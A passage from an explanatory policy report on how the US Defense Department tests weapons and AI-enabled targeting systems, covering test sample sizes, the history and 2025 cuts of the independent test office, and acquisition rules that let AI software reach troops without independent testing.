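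Testers can reduce the count by asking for less than full proof in every combination. Combinatorial testing covers every interaction between a few conditions at a time. These nine cases include every pair of levels, such as snow with night or a low drone with a parked tank:

| Ground | Light | Drone height | Tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | Day | Low | Moving |
| Desert | Dusk | Middle | Parked |
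| Desert | Night | High | Under a net |
| Forest | Day | Middle | Under a net |
| Forest | Dusk | High | Moving |
| Forest | Night | Low | Parked |
| Snow | Day | High | Parked |
| Snow | Dusk | Low | Under a net |
| Snow | Night | Middle | Moving |

The case for combinatorial testing is that interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures in ordinary software, according to *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022). A conventional program also tends to fail every time a faulty combination occurs, so one trial may be enough to reveal it. But an image recogniser may miss one tank in snow and find the next. Wiesbrock therefore objects to combinatorial testing of AI, because the method was designed to reduce the number of tests and ignores how often each case arises.

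Testers can partly answer the objection by repeating each of the nine cases 299 times with different pictures. This gives every pair of conditions 299 trials and takes 2,691 trials in total, a ninth of the full count. But none of the nine cases has a high drone over snow at night, and a failure can depend on three conditions together, as it did for the tracker that lost large, fast targets at night. Covering every set of three conditions would take 27 cases and 8,073 trials.

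Pooling goes further by using results from one condition or version to estimate performance in another. The Army's Stryker armoured vehicle comes in several variants on a common chassis. In operational testing, the commander's version broke down once in 8,494 miles. That suggested very high reliability, but no single vehicle had driven more than 2,000 miles. IDA combined these results with data from other variants and developmental tests, and got a much lower and more believable reliability estimate.

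The case for pooling results across Stryker variants rests on their shared chassis. Two versions of a recogniser may share most of their training data and still fail on different pictures. Pooling results from similar conditions is also harder to justify for a recogniser than for a vehicle or a radar, whose performance usually changes gradually. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that learned systems often behave unpredictably after small changes in input, and that no theory lets testers infer how a system will behave between the points they tested. It concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

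Simulation can supply cases too dangerous or rare to stage, but testers need real trials to check it. Chance reports that when the Navy considered halving the number of live shots for a new anti-ship missile, an analysis showed that the remaining shots would be too few to detect a disagreement between the simulation and reality. The Navy's testers kept the original number. Synthetic images for testing AI need the same kind of check against real ones.

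The number of trials needed also depends on how reliable the system has to be. At 99 per cent reliability, a headquarters that receives 1,000 recommendations a day would get about ten bad ones. Lugo and Davis found that the Pentagon's core rules for buying software give too little guidance on how to accept a system whose results vary by chance, although supplementary guidance covers more. Someone, preferably a commander who will have to live with the errors, has to choose the required reliability and confidence before the test.

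### AI agents

The arithmetic is hardest to apply to AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own sources and tools. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project to have agents scan intelligence and offer options to commanders. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sample of trials can represent a system's full range of behavior only if testers can divide up or limit what the system might do, and that this is harder with agents.

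If an agent takes 20 steps and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, only about 82 per cent of its runs will be free of error. In practice the steps aren't independent, because each output becomes the next input. An early mistake can spoil everything after it, or a later step can correct it. Testers therefore can't calculate the reliability of a run from tests of single steps, and have to treat the whole run as one trial. If each run lasts an hour, 299 trials take 299 hours.

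An agent that remembers earlier work may also change from week to week without any update, so the count can go out of date. Richard and colleagues think that testers can still support narrow claims about a limited mission if they measure the variation between runs, and that each result should state the conditions under which it expires. For an agent with a memory, one such condition could be a set number of days in use, after which testers would either repeat the runs or restore the memory to its tested state.

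## How independent test offices arose, and who tests military AI

Anyone who runs a weapons trial makes choices that can bias the result, such as which weather to include, who operates the weapon, what to count as a failure and when to stop firing. Developers can bias a trial without meaning to. The staff at Newport believed in the Mark 14 torpedo and chose tests that suited that belief. Over the next forty years, American reformers took these choices away from developers, first within each armed service and then, through the 1983 law, across the whole Pentagon.

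### Separate testers in each service

The Navy acted first, in response to kamikaze pilots, who crashed their aircraft into ships. On 2 July 1945 it formed a task force under Vice Admiral W. A. Lee to find tactics and equipment to counter them. The Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR) traces its origin to that unit. Lee's force belonged to the Atlantic Fleet, so it had no designs of its own to defend.

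According to AFOTEC, its present operational test centre, the Air Force had a much bigger test organisation but got less from it. During the Second World War the Air Proving Ground ran more than 2,800 tests, but factories were turning out aircraft too fast for the results to change much. Its post-war successor had more than 11,000 people by 1957 but little influence over designs or purchases, and the Air Force abolished it that year. The Air Force then left testing to its major commands, which developed aircraft and flew them.

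The Vietnam War discredited that arrangement. Besides the trouble with the M16 rifle, Department of Defense studies found major deficiencies in 21 of 22 weapon systems sent to South-East Asia between 1965 and 1970. The Air Force lost three of the first six F-111 strike aircraft it deployed there. AFOTEC, which has an interest in blaming a lack of testing, says only that some people drew that conclusion.

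President Nixon had already appointed a Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, under Gilbert Fitzhugh, to review how the Pentagon was organised and how it bought weapons, according to the Pentagon magazine Defense AT&L (2014). The panel's researchers consulted more than 60 experienced testers for its *Staff Report on Operational Test and Evaluation* (1970). The researchers found a growing tendency to treat success in "functional" tests, which checked a weapon against its contract, as proof that it was fit for combat. They considered a system that functioned perfectly but couldn't cope with the enemy of its day "worse than useless".

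The researchers concluded that testing worked best when the testers reported directly to the chief of their service and were independent of both the developer and the user. Troops want weapons that work, but the command that will use a weapon has usually asked for it, defended its budget and planned around its arrival. According to AFOTEC's *A Brief History of the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center* (2022), more and more members of Congress had decided that neither the developing nor the using commands were impartial about their major weapons.

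The staff report also called for a civilian-led test group under the Deputy Secretary of Defense, with its own substantial budget. A service that pays for tests from the same budget as new equipment will be tempted to cut the tests. The panel printed the staff report without endorsing all of it, but did recommend an independent test organisation in each service. According to Acquisition Talk's *4 recommendations from George Stigler on weapons acquisition* (2019), the economist George Stigler, a panel member, added that operational testing was "almost non-existent" in weapons buying.

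Deputy Secretary David Packard acted on much of this in 1971. He required operational tests before major purchases, run by independent agencies that reported to the service chiefs and used production-representative equipment. The Navy made OPTEVFOR its sole independent test agency that year. The Army created an agency in 1972, the Air Force opened its centre in January 1974, and the Marine Corps followed in 1978. Against the staff report's advice, Packard gave the Pentagon's own oversight of testing to a deputy of the research and engineering chief, the official responsible for developing weapons.

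### The 1983 law

By 1983 critics of this compromise came from both parties. That June, GAO, the congressional auditor, told senators that the Pentagon was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how they would perform, according to a summary of its testimony, *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983). Testers did not have enough flying targets or enough equipment to imitate enemy radars. The Pentagon's data sheets for Congress sometimes left out test results and known weaknesses. GAO also suspected that a weapon's priority, its long lead time and pressure from interest groups were outweighing bad test results in officials' decisions.

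The conservative Heritage Foundation agreed. Asman (1983) argued in *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* that rushed and dubious weapons were eroding public support for higher defence spending. Senators David Pryor, a Democrat, and Nancy Kassebaum and William Roth, both Republicans, sponsored the proposal, according to *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group that has defended the test office for years. The senators attached their proposal to the annual defence bill, and it became law that September.

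Congress protected the Director's independence with several rules. The President needs the Senate's consent to appoint a Director and must explain any removal to both houses of Congress. The Director can report views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. The office sends Congress an annual report, and a separate report on each major weapon before the full-rate production decision, when the Pentagon commits to buying in quantity. The law also bars a contractor's employees from the operational test of their company's weapon, except in jobs they would do in war.

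The power that matters most from day to day is probably approving test plans. GAO's *Impact of DOD's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (1997) drew on talks with more than three dozen officials and analysts, and concluded that the services cooperate with the Director mainly because they need that approval. It lets the Director insist on a harder trial while there's still time to hold it, rather than only complain afterward that the trial was too easy.

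### The Sergeant York and the Bradley

The Reagan administration did not fill the post until 1985, when Jack Krings became the first Director. Almost immediately, his office had to consider the Army's Sergeant York, a tracked anti-aircraft gun meant to protect tanks from helicopters and low-flying jets. To save time and money, Ford Aerospace had assembled it from parts that had worked elsewhere: the chassis of an M48 tank, a radar derived from the one in the F-16 fighter, and 40-millimetre guns of Swedish design.

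The gun's radar had trouble picking out a helicopter hovering low among trees, and its old chassis could not keep pace with the new tanks the gun was supposed to guard. The Army began buying the gun in 1982, before its full operational test. In 1985 crews used it in mock battles in California and fired it at drones in New Mexico. That August Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it. He said the tests had shown that any further improvement would be marginal and not worth the cost. By then the newest Soviet helicopters also carried missiles that outranged it.

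The new office deserves only part of the credit for this, though people often call it the office's first victory. Journalists and members of Congress had attacked the gun for years, and Krings had been in the job for only a few months. But the trials showed Weinberger how the whole weapon performed in a battle, which nobody could have worked out from the record of each part.

Another dispute in the same years concerned the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle along with fuel, cannon shells and anti-tank missiles. James Burton, an Air Force colonel on the Defense Secretary's staff, wanted the Army to fire Soviet-type weapons at Bradleys loaded for combat to find out what would happen to the people inside. The Army's ballistics laboratory preferred controlled shots at components and partly loaded vehicles to improve its computer model of damage.

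The laboratory argued, reasonably, that everyone already knew a large anti-tank weapon would go through a Bradley's armour, and that firing at a fully loaded Bradley could destroy the whole vehicle for a single result. Burton replied that the model could not predict how fire, fuel and ammunition would act together, and in his memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), he accused the Army's testers of making the early shots too easy. Whoever had the better method, the Army should not have been the one to decide that the shots most likely to embarrass it were a waste of money.

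Congress mostly sided with Burton. In 1986 it passed the live-fire test law. Before a vehicle, ship or aircraft enters full production, testers must take one configured for combat and fire munitions at it that it is likely to face, with emphasis on crew casualties. The Secretary of Defense can waive the full test if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must tell Congress. In 1994 Congress gave the Director oversight of these tests too. The Army added armour and protective linings to later Bradleys and moved their fuel and ammunition storage.

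### Evidence of the office's effect

For its 1997 audit GAO looked at 13 weapon programmes and asked what the Director's involvement had changed. In several of them, the service had wanted a lighter test:

| System | What the service wanted | What the Director required | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin anti-tank missile | To rely on technical tests after more than 50 design changes | A new operational test, in which troops first carried the missiles as they would in the field | Some missiles would not leave the launch tube, and the Army redesigned a faulty part |
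| C-17 transport aircraft | To leave mass parachute drops until after the production decision | A drop of troops and equipment | Turbulence behind aircraft in close formation could collapse parachutes |
| F-14D fighter's radar jammer | To check that the jammer worked with the aircraft's electronics | 18 more flights to see whether it protected the aircraft | Testers could answer the question that mattered to the crew |
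| M1A2 tank | No further test after faults in the first | A follow-on test | The turret still moved without a command, and the Army fixed it before a third round |

The Director's demands could also help a weapon's case. In tests of the Longbow version of the Apache helicopter, the Director insisted that a company flying the old version take part for comparison. The Longbow achieved 300 kills and hit no friendly forces, while the old version achieved 75 kills and hit friendly forces 34 times. Without this comparison, the Army could not have shown how much better the new helicopter was.

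Some of the changes concerned how data was handled. On a radar upgrade for the E-3 surveillance aircraft, the Director excluded people who had flown in the engineering tests and had service personnel trained to extract the data, so the contractor no longer did it. With Joint STARS, an aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground, hills sometimes blocked the radar's view. The Air Force wanted to record "nothing significant to report" for those periods, although the crew could not see anything. Testers of an AI targeting system would make the same error if they scored a blank screen as an empty area.

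The audit is good evidence that the office led to harder tests, but much weaker evidence on whether those tests were worth their cost. GAO had no comparison group of programmes without a Director, and it conceded that nobody could measure how far the office deterred people from writing weak test plans. GAO was also not neutral, since it had backed the 1983 bill and opposed an attempt to weaken the office in 1994.

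In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel on acquisition law accused the office of unnecessary oversight, excessive demands for detail, and interference with the services' judgement about how to test and when to involve contractors. Service officials told GAO that many extra tests were either unnecessary or unrealistic for the money they had. These complaints have some merit, because the Director is responsible only for how weapons perform in tests, while a programme manager also has to meet a budget and a schedule. The Director can therefore ask for more tests without having to find the money or time for them. Without standard accounts of what tests cost, nobody can say how much of the complaint is justified.

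GAO found that the services' own test commanders almost unanimously supported the Director. Their staff said it was easier to voice an unpopular finding when the Director separately agreed with it. The Director's office repeats some of the services' work, but it also protects the services' testers from their own chain of command, which partly answers the charge of duplication.

Britain and Germany have no such office. In Britain each service has trials units, and QinetiQ, a company formed from government defence laboratories and later privatised, runs many of the ranges. No British official has the Director's duty to report to the legislature on each major weapon. After noise and vibration injured soldiers in trials of the Ajax armoured vehicle, a 2023 review by the barrister Clive Sheldon found that senior people had been slow to act on warnings from the trials unit and government scientists.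 Germany's technical test centres belong to the agency that buys the equipment, and the service that will use it runs the operational trials.

### The cuts of 2025 and the missing reports

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, removed all but one of its senior executives and ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year. The 96 lost posts could hardly account for more than a tenth of that, so most of the projected saving must have depended on contracts.

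Hegseth said the cuts would improve the "lethality, readiness, and efficiency" of the armed forces. He gave a fuller argument that November, when he announced a wider overhaul of weapons buying: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The idea is that a late weapon endangers troops more than a faulty one. That may be true of a cheap drone that its maker can improve every month. But it is a poor reason to cut the testers, because accepting faults to get weapons sooner makes sense only if someone knows roughly how serious the faults are.

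Auditors examined the effect in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published that June. GAO's count of authorised civilian posts starts lower than the 126 in the news report, but it shows the same collapse and a partial recovery:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
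| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The oversight list of programmes whose testing the Director supervises shrank from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. (POGO counts a fall from 251 to 152.) Before the order, the four warfare areas had 62 civilian posts for 265 programmes, or about four programmes per post. In June 2025 they had 17 posts for what became a list of 173, or about ten programmes per post, and by January the ratio was about six. These ratios leave out military staff and contractors, but they suggest that shortening the list did not make up for the lost staff.

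Some programmes were removed because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because the office decided that it no longer needed to watch them. But the staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, because IDA holds the archive. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught. Such a case would take years to appear, and would be harder to recognise with fewer testers.

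The office then became harder for outsiders to follow. On 30 July 2026 it removed the links to annual reports going back 25 years, according to POGO (2026). The Pentagon called this a proactive measure for operational security. 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, described the concern as enemies using AI to exploit the data. That is plausible, since software can now piece together weaknesses scattered over thousands of unclassified pages. But the files were still reachable at their old addresses on 17 August, so removing the links would have done little to stop a foreign intelligence service. POGO believes the removal breaks laws requiring an unclassified annual report and its publication, and has posted copies.

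Most proposals would restore the office. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth in August to demand an explanation. GAO made no formal recommendations but raised questions for Congress about whether to write fast-track programmes into the Director's legal duties, whether to let the Director decide staffing and the rank of deputies, and whether the Pentagon should own its archive of test data. The deputies whose posts were abolished had ranked roughly level with two-star generals, which helped in arguments with the services. Congress had also ordered the office to explain, within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, how the cuts affected testing, but the office had not done so by May. The 1970 staff report suggested a larger change, a single Defense Test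 Agency with broad authority over testing.

### Who is independent for AI

Four kinds of organisation could test an AI targeting system, and the ones that know most about the software tend to have the most to gain from its success:

| Possible tester | Best informed about | Answers to | Stake or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | The model and its training data | Its owners and customers | Sells the product |
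| The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) | Methods for testing AI | The research and engineering chief | Has the job of speeding up adoption |
| A service test agency | Units, missions and ranges | The chief of its service | The service may have asked for the system |
| The Director | Results across all the services | The Secretary of Defense and Congress | Half the civilian posts it had in May 2025 |

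The rule that keeps contractors out of operational tests is harder to apply to AI vendors. Software companies often station engineers with the headquarters that use their products, where they fix data feeds and adjust settings. If those engineers would also be there in a war, the law lets them do the same work in the test. The Director handled this sensibly in the Navy's tests of the Tomahawk missile, where contractors maintained the equipment, as they do in real operations, and only ship's crews operated it. For a targeting system, the tester would have to decide beforehand which adjustments count as maintenance, because an engineer who raises the threshold during the trial in response to analysts' complaints about false alarms improves the test score as well as the software.

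The CDAO leads the adoption of AI across the Pentagon and is also responsible for its safe use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, shows both jobs inside a single unit, the Responsible AI Division, which was to build trust in AI through testing and monitoring, and so speed adoption, while also removing regulatory barriers. The CDAO's mission statement promises speed and "taking calculated risks". This doesn't make its testers dishonest. Developers need good tests, and the office has helped write testing guidance and tools. But its success depends on how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, so it is in much the same position as the programme offices that led Congress to create the Director.

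The CDAO has also moved closer to the developers. Until August 2025 it reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon then placed it under the research and engineering chief, where Packard had put oversight of testing in 1971. Some analysts warned that the move would sideline the office. Andrew Mapes, its acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move let the staff "move much more quickly". Both could be right, but greater speed doesn't address the complaint made in 1983, that testers under the development chief lacked independence.

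Service test agencies are better placed because their staff know how a brigade or an air operations centre works and don't build software. But each agency tests for one service, while Maven serves them all. An Army trial of Maven could miss a failure that appears only when Air Force planners and Navy ships work from the same list of targets. The Blue Ribbon staff found in 1970 that the Pentagon had no effective way to run operational tests across services, and recommended that the new civilian group make fixing this an early task.

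That leaves the Director, whose office also wrote the Pentagon's manual for testing AI. The law covers major programmes and any others that the Director designates. It might not cover a software subscription, or a new feature in a product the Pentagon already owns, unless someone in the office notices it and has time to act. The office's record with fast-track programmes isn't encouraging, since it received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of them and by February 2026 was watching 15 of about 110. The office lost two directorates in the reorganisation, and one of them had handled policy and emerging technologies, which would seem to include AI.

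### The October 2026 audit

If no one independent tests an AI system, the Pentagon falls back on its internal rules for responsible AI. A 2021 memo set out six tenets that call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. For its October audit, GAO asked ten components, including the four main services and Special Operations Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), every component had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance, but four said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after fielding. Six had identified risks in operational use.

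Ten projects are too few to show how common these answers are among the 378 the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, and GAO cautioned against generalising. Some of the projects were at an early stage. The people answering were also describing their own work, so any bias in their answers is probably favourable. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, pointed out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets come from a memo and don't have the force of a department instruction.

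The staffing figures are firmer evidence. The Pentagon authorised ten Responsible AI posts at the CDAO in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. The council meant to share lessons between components did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendations to write a charter for the council and act on staffing, but had done neither by 22 October. Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

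Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force respondent told GAO that companies' proprietary models gave too little insight into their data and algorithms, and that a Marine Corps respondent said the responsible-AI tools were not available on classified networks, where most targeting work happens.

Filling the seven empty posts would help, but the people in them would still work for the office that promotes AI, so they would not be independent testers. It makes more sense to divide the work. Vendors and the CDAO can run the developmental tests, since they know the models best. A service agency, or a joint team for systems like Maven, can run the trial with real staff officers. The Director would approve the plan, hold the independent test dataset and report the result to Congress.

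The main objection is that few people understand both AI and military operations, and most of them work for the companies or the CDAO. Independence does not solve this problem, as the German navy's separate trials command showed with its torpedoes. But the Director's office needs only a small group who can write a hard test and read the logs. It could borrow them from the CDAO or the services for two or three years, as long as they don't grade systems they helped to build. The law does not require the Director to supervise trials of AI targeting systems that fall outside the major programmes, and acting on GAO's questions for Congress would close that gap for only some of those systems.

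## Whether a test can hold back fielding

An honest report from an independent tester may have no effect if troops already have the weapon. Congress tried to prevent this by requiring the Pentagon to wait for the Director's report before buying a major weapon in quantity. The rule works by delaying mass production, which AI software doesn't need, so it fits such software badly.

### The production rule

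A manufacturer usually builds a small batch of a new weapon before the main order, a stage called low-rate initial production. Under the U.S. Code, its purposes include supplying units representative of the final production version for operational tests and setting up a factory that can increase output once the tests succeed.

Section 4171 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1989, bars a major programme from going beyond low-rate production until testers have completed the initial operational test. A study that relies only on computer models or design documents doesn't count as a test. The Director then reports whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Officials can't make the full-rate production decision until the congressional defence committees have that report. The Secretary of Defense may attach comments but can't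 alter the text. The programme pays for the tests from its own budget, which probably makes them less popular with programme managers.

The rule makes officials wait for the report, but they don't have to agree with it. In January 2014 the Pentagon approved the P-8A patrol aircraft for full-rate production, although Michael Gilmore had judged it not effective for two of its main missions.

Section 4171 doesn't stop the Pentagon from using a weapon in operations before the production decision either. If the Pentagon does so, the Director only has to report as soon as practicable afterwards. Low-rate production can also run to hundreds of weapons. Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 F-35 fighters by the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, and American pilots had been flying the aircraft in combat for more than five years.

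So the law guarantees that Congress, which controls the money, receives the Director's unfavorable findings before all the planned purchases are made, but it does not give the Director a veto. The law works only to the extent that Congress reads those findings.

### Faster ways to buy

Over the past decade or so Congress and the Pentagon have opened several purchasing routes that avoid some or all of this:

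| Route | Meant for | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Major programme | The largest weapons | An operational test and the Director's report, before full-rate production |
| Middle tier | Prototypes and nearly finished designs that troops could have within about five years | Tests that the service plans itself, unless the Director takes on the programme |
| Software pathway | Software that developers release in frequent updates | Tests under Pentagon rules, with no production decision to wait for |
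| Urgent needs | Equipment that troops in a conflict need quickly | A short performance assessment before deployment |

The Director's staff told GAO they were worried that the armed services could use the middle tier to avoid certain operational and live-fire testing requirements. They did not report that this had happened, but so few middle-tier efforts were on the oversight list that hardly anyone would have been in a position to notice.

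Congress told the Pentagon not to treat software pathway programmes as major programmes, as the law-firm note *DOD Mandates Use of Software Acquisition Pathway for Software Development Procurements* explains, so section 4171 does not apply to them automatically, whatever they cost. The Pentagon has since made this pathway the standard route for developing software.

The route for urgent needs is stricter than it sounds. According to *Urgent Capability Acquisition*, a guide from DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, officials may accept a much shorter test plan. But the Director monitors all such programmes to decide which to supervise, and approves the test plans for those. The assessment comes before deployment rather than before mass production, and deployment is the stage that matters for software.

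### Why software has no production run

Suppose an army wants 20,000 radios and builds 500 for the first batch. The production rule works only because the army can still avoid buying the other 97.5 per cent if the operational test goes badly.

Once a targeting program runs in one headquarters, giving it to another takes little more than new accounts and some training, so no official has to decide to make 19,500 more. The Maven Smart System spread through the armed forces without reaching a stage like full-rate production, where section 4171 could have applied.

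Software does need one approval, called an "authority to operate", before it goes on a military network. Officials base this approval on security, checking whether the program could let an intruder in or leak secrets. A secure program can easily pass even if it recommends the wrong buildings as targets.

Congress could also withhold the money for next year's licences, but this is a clumsy power, since by then the staff may have organised their work around the software and let the old methods lapse.

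### What the rules for AI require

The Department of Defense manual for testing AI covers systems bought by any of these routes, so it applies more widely than the production rule. But it is narrower in the kinds of AI it covers. The December 2024 text excludes both generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, as DARPA's dogfighting program did. Developers now train most leading language models partly by reinforcement learning, so the manual excludes those models for both reasons.

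For a system like Maven, the manual directs testers to evaluate the image recogniser together with the other models around it, but one of those is a language model that the manual doesn't cover. The Pentagon's general testing instruction still applies, so testers can examine the whole system, but they have no agreed method for the language model. Even for the part it covers, the manual doesn't require a good test result before fielding. It requires test plans, withheld data and monitoring after fielding.

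The Director approves test plans only for programmes on the oversight list. The version dated 26 February 2026 includes joint command and control, and also TITAN, an Army ground station that uses AI to turn sensor data into targets. It has no entry called Maven Smart System. Maven could fall under the joint command-and-control entry, so the list doesn't establish whether the Director's staff are testing it.

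DOT&E dated a newer list 14 May and cleared it for public release a week later, according to its *Publications* page. By August, its *T&E Oversight List* (2026) page linked only to a 2 July version that requires a government access card to open. POGO has collected the older lists it could find, but DOT&E issues them irregularly, so an outsider can't be sure of having them all. It ought to be easy to learn from public documents whether the Director supervises the military's most widely used targeting software.

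Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy treats testing mainly as something that slows AI down. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to fast fielding, along with data-sharing rules and hiring. It requires the CDAO to set measures of how fast AI reaches users and report them monthly for the leading projects. It also makes the ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release a primary criterion in future purchases.

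A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Hegseth said that such barriers, including testing, "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The board can't waive section 4171, which is a statute, but the manual and most of the testing requirements for a program on the software pathway are not statutes. The board could therefore presumably excuse a targeting system from nearly all of those requirements. It may not have used its power this way, and it may spend most of its time on data access and paperwork. Still, the production rule covers the weapons that Congress had in mind in 1989, while the testing of AI software depends on rules that the board can waive at a monthly meeting.

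The 30-day target leaves more time for testing than it seems to. In the earlier example, reviewing 24,219 recommendations from a tank recogniser took about 2,000 hours. Twenty analysts could do that in thirteen working days if the pictures, scoring rules and logging software were ready before the model was released. If testers start collecting pictures on release day, they will miss the deadline or skip the test.

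President Trump's June 2026 national security memorandum on AI is harder to classify. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes orders to bring in the most advanced models quickly from several vendors and to assure that fielded systems are "robust, steerable, controllable". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum and an executive order of the same week as a turn towards caution. The memorandum also orders the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. According to Small Wars Journal, the revision might relax the rules for lower-risk uses while keeping people in control of lethal ones. Whether or not it does, the revision would mainly affect autonomous weapons, not Maven.

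The annual defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026 requires a new team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The CDAO leads the team, which must assess major AI systems by 2028 and close by 2030, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). If the Pentagon keeps its 30-day promise, it will have replaced its language models many times by 2028.

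Congress has also been working on a quicker test. Jones (2025), whose *After DOT&E* welcomes the reorganisation of the Director's office, saw the Senate's proposal for an alternative testing pathway, initially for software, as recognition that the old process was too slow. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would already amend that pathway, and would withhold some money until the Pentagon reports on how it runs the software pathway and revises it.

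The House text bears most directly on targeting. A May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would make the Pentagon update its policies for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force. The new policies would have to set requirements for approval, testing, human involvement and rapid revalidation according to risk, and they would cover systems in which a person gives the order. The draft would also have the CDAO set up a framework for deploying new models rapidly. As of mid-October, the full House and the Senate committee had each passed their own bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

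The House provision could lead to a policy that lets test results block fielding, but the Pentagon would write that policy. If it required "testing" without naming a result that stops deployment, it would be no stronger than the manual.

### The Predator and the mine-resistant vehicles

People who want to loosen these rules can cite good cases. The best known is the Predator, a slow propeller-driven surveillance drone that flew over Bosnia in 1995, years before its operational test in 2000. In the autumn of 2001 the Director judged it neither effective nor suitable because rain and other ordinary weather kept it from its missions, it located targets inaccurately, and it was unreliable. American forces were then already flying it over Afghanistan, sometimes with missiles, and commanders soon considered it one of their most valuable tools for finding al-Qaeda and Taliban leaders.

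The Predator's usefulness over Afghanistan doesn't mean the testers were wrong. The Air Force had asked for a drone that worked in most weather and against a range of enemies, and the Predator didn't. There it flew in mostly clear skies against an enemy with hardly any air defences. It could also watch one house all day without risking a pilot, which no other aircraft could do. A commander who had read the report would have known to keep the drone out of icing cloud and still have had good reason to use it. The report didn't ground the Predator, and the case is a strong argument against banning a weapon because it got a bad test report, which section 4171 doesn't do.

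The mine-resistant vehicles are a better model for fielding equipment quickly. Roadside bombs in Iraq were killing American troops in flat-bottomed vehicles, and heavier trucks with V-shaped hulls could deflect the blast. In 2007 the Pentagon made these trucks its top purchasing priority and ordered thousands from several manufacturers at once. It first blew up sample vehicles and dropped designs that did badly, but it did not wait for a complete operational test. Trials of how well troops could use the trucks day to day took place during production.

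Before anyone drove the vehicle in combat, the Pentagon answered the one question that could not wait, which was whether the people inside would survive. It accepted not knowing the rest, and many of the trucks proved too heavy and top-heavy for Afghanistan's bad roads, so the Pentagon had to buy a lighter type. That was expensive, but leaving troops in the old vehicles for another year would have been much worse.

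Marines in Iraq urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles in February 2005, but the request stalled in the Marine Corps's own bureaucracy. Most of the delay that led to deaths came before there was anything to test.

The wider evidence on delay is thin but supports the same conclusion. In 2011 the Director's office and the Pentagon's purchasing office looked at several dozen late programmes. In most of them, testing had exposed a fault that took time to fix, and problems with running the tests were much rarer. The Director's office had an obvious interest in that finding. But Congress's auditors reported in 2015 that serious disputes over operational testing had affected only about one in ten of the programmes that the Director oversaw, usually with limited effects on cost and schedule. These programmes were mostly ships, aircraft and vehicles that took a decade to develop. The evidence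 does not settle the matter for AI, because a two-month test that adds little to a ten-year programme could take up half the useful life of a model that its maker replaces every few months.

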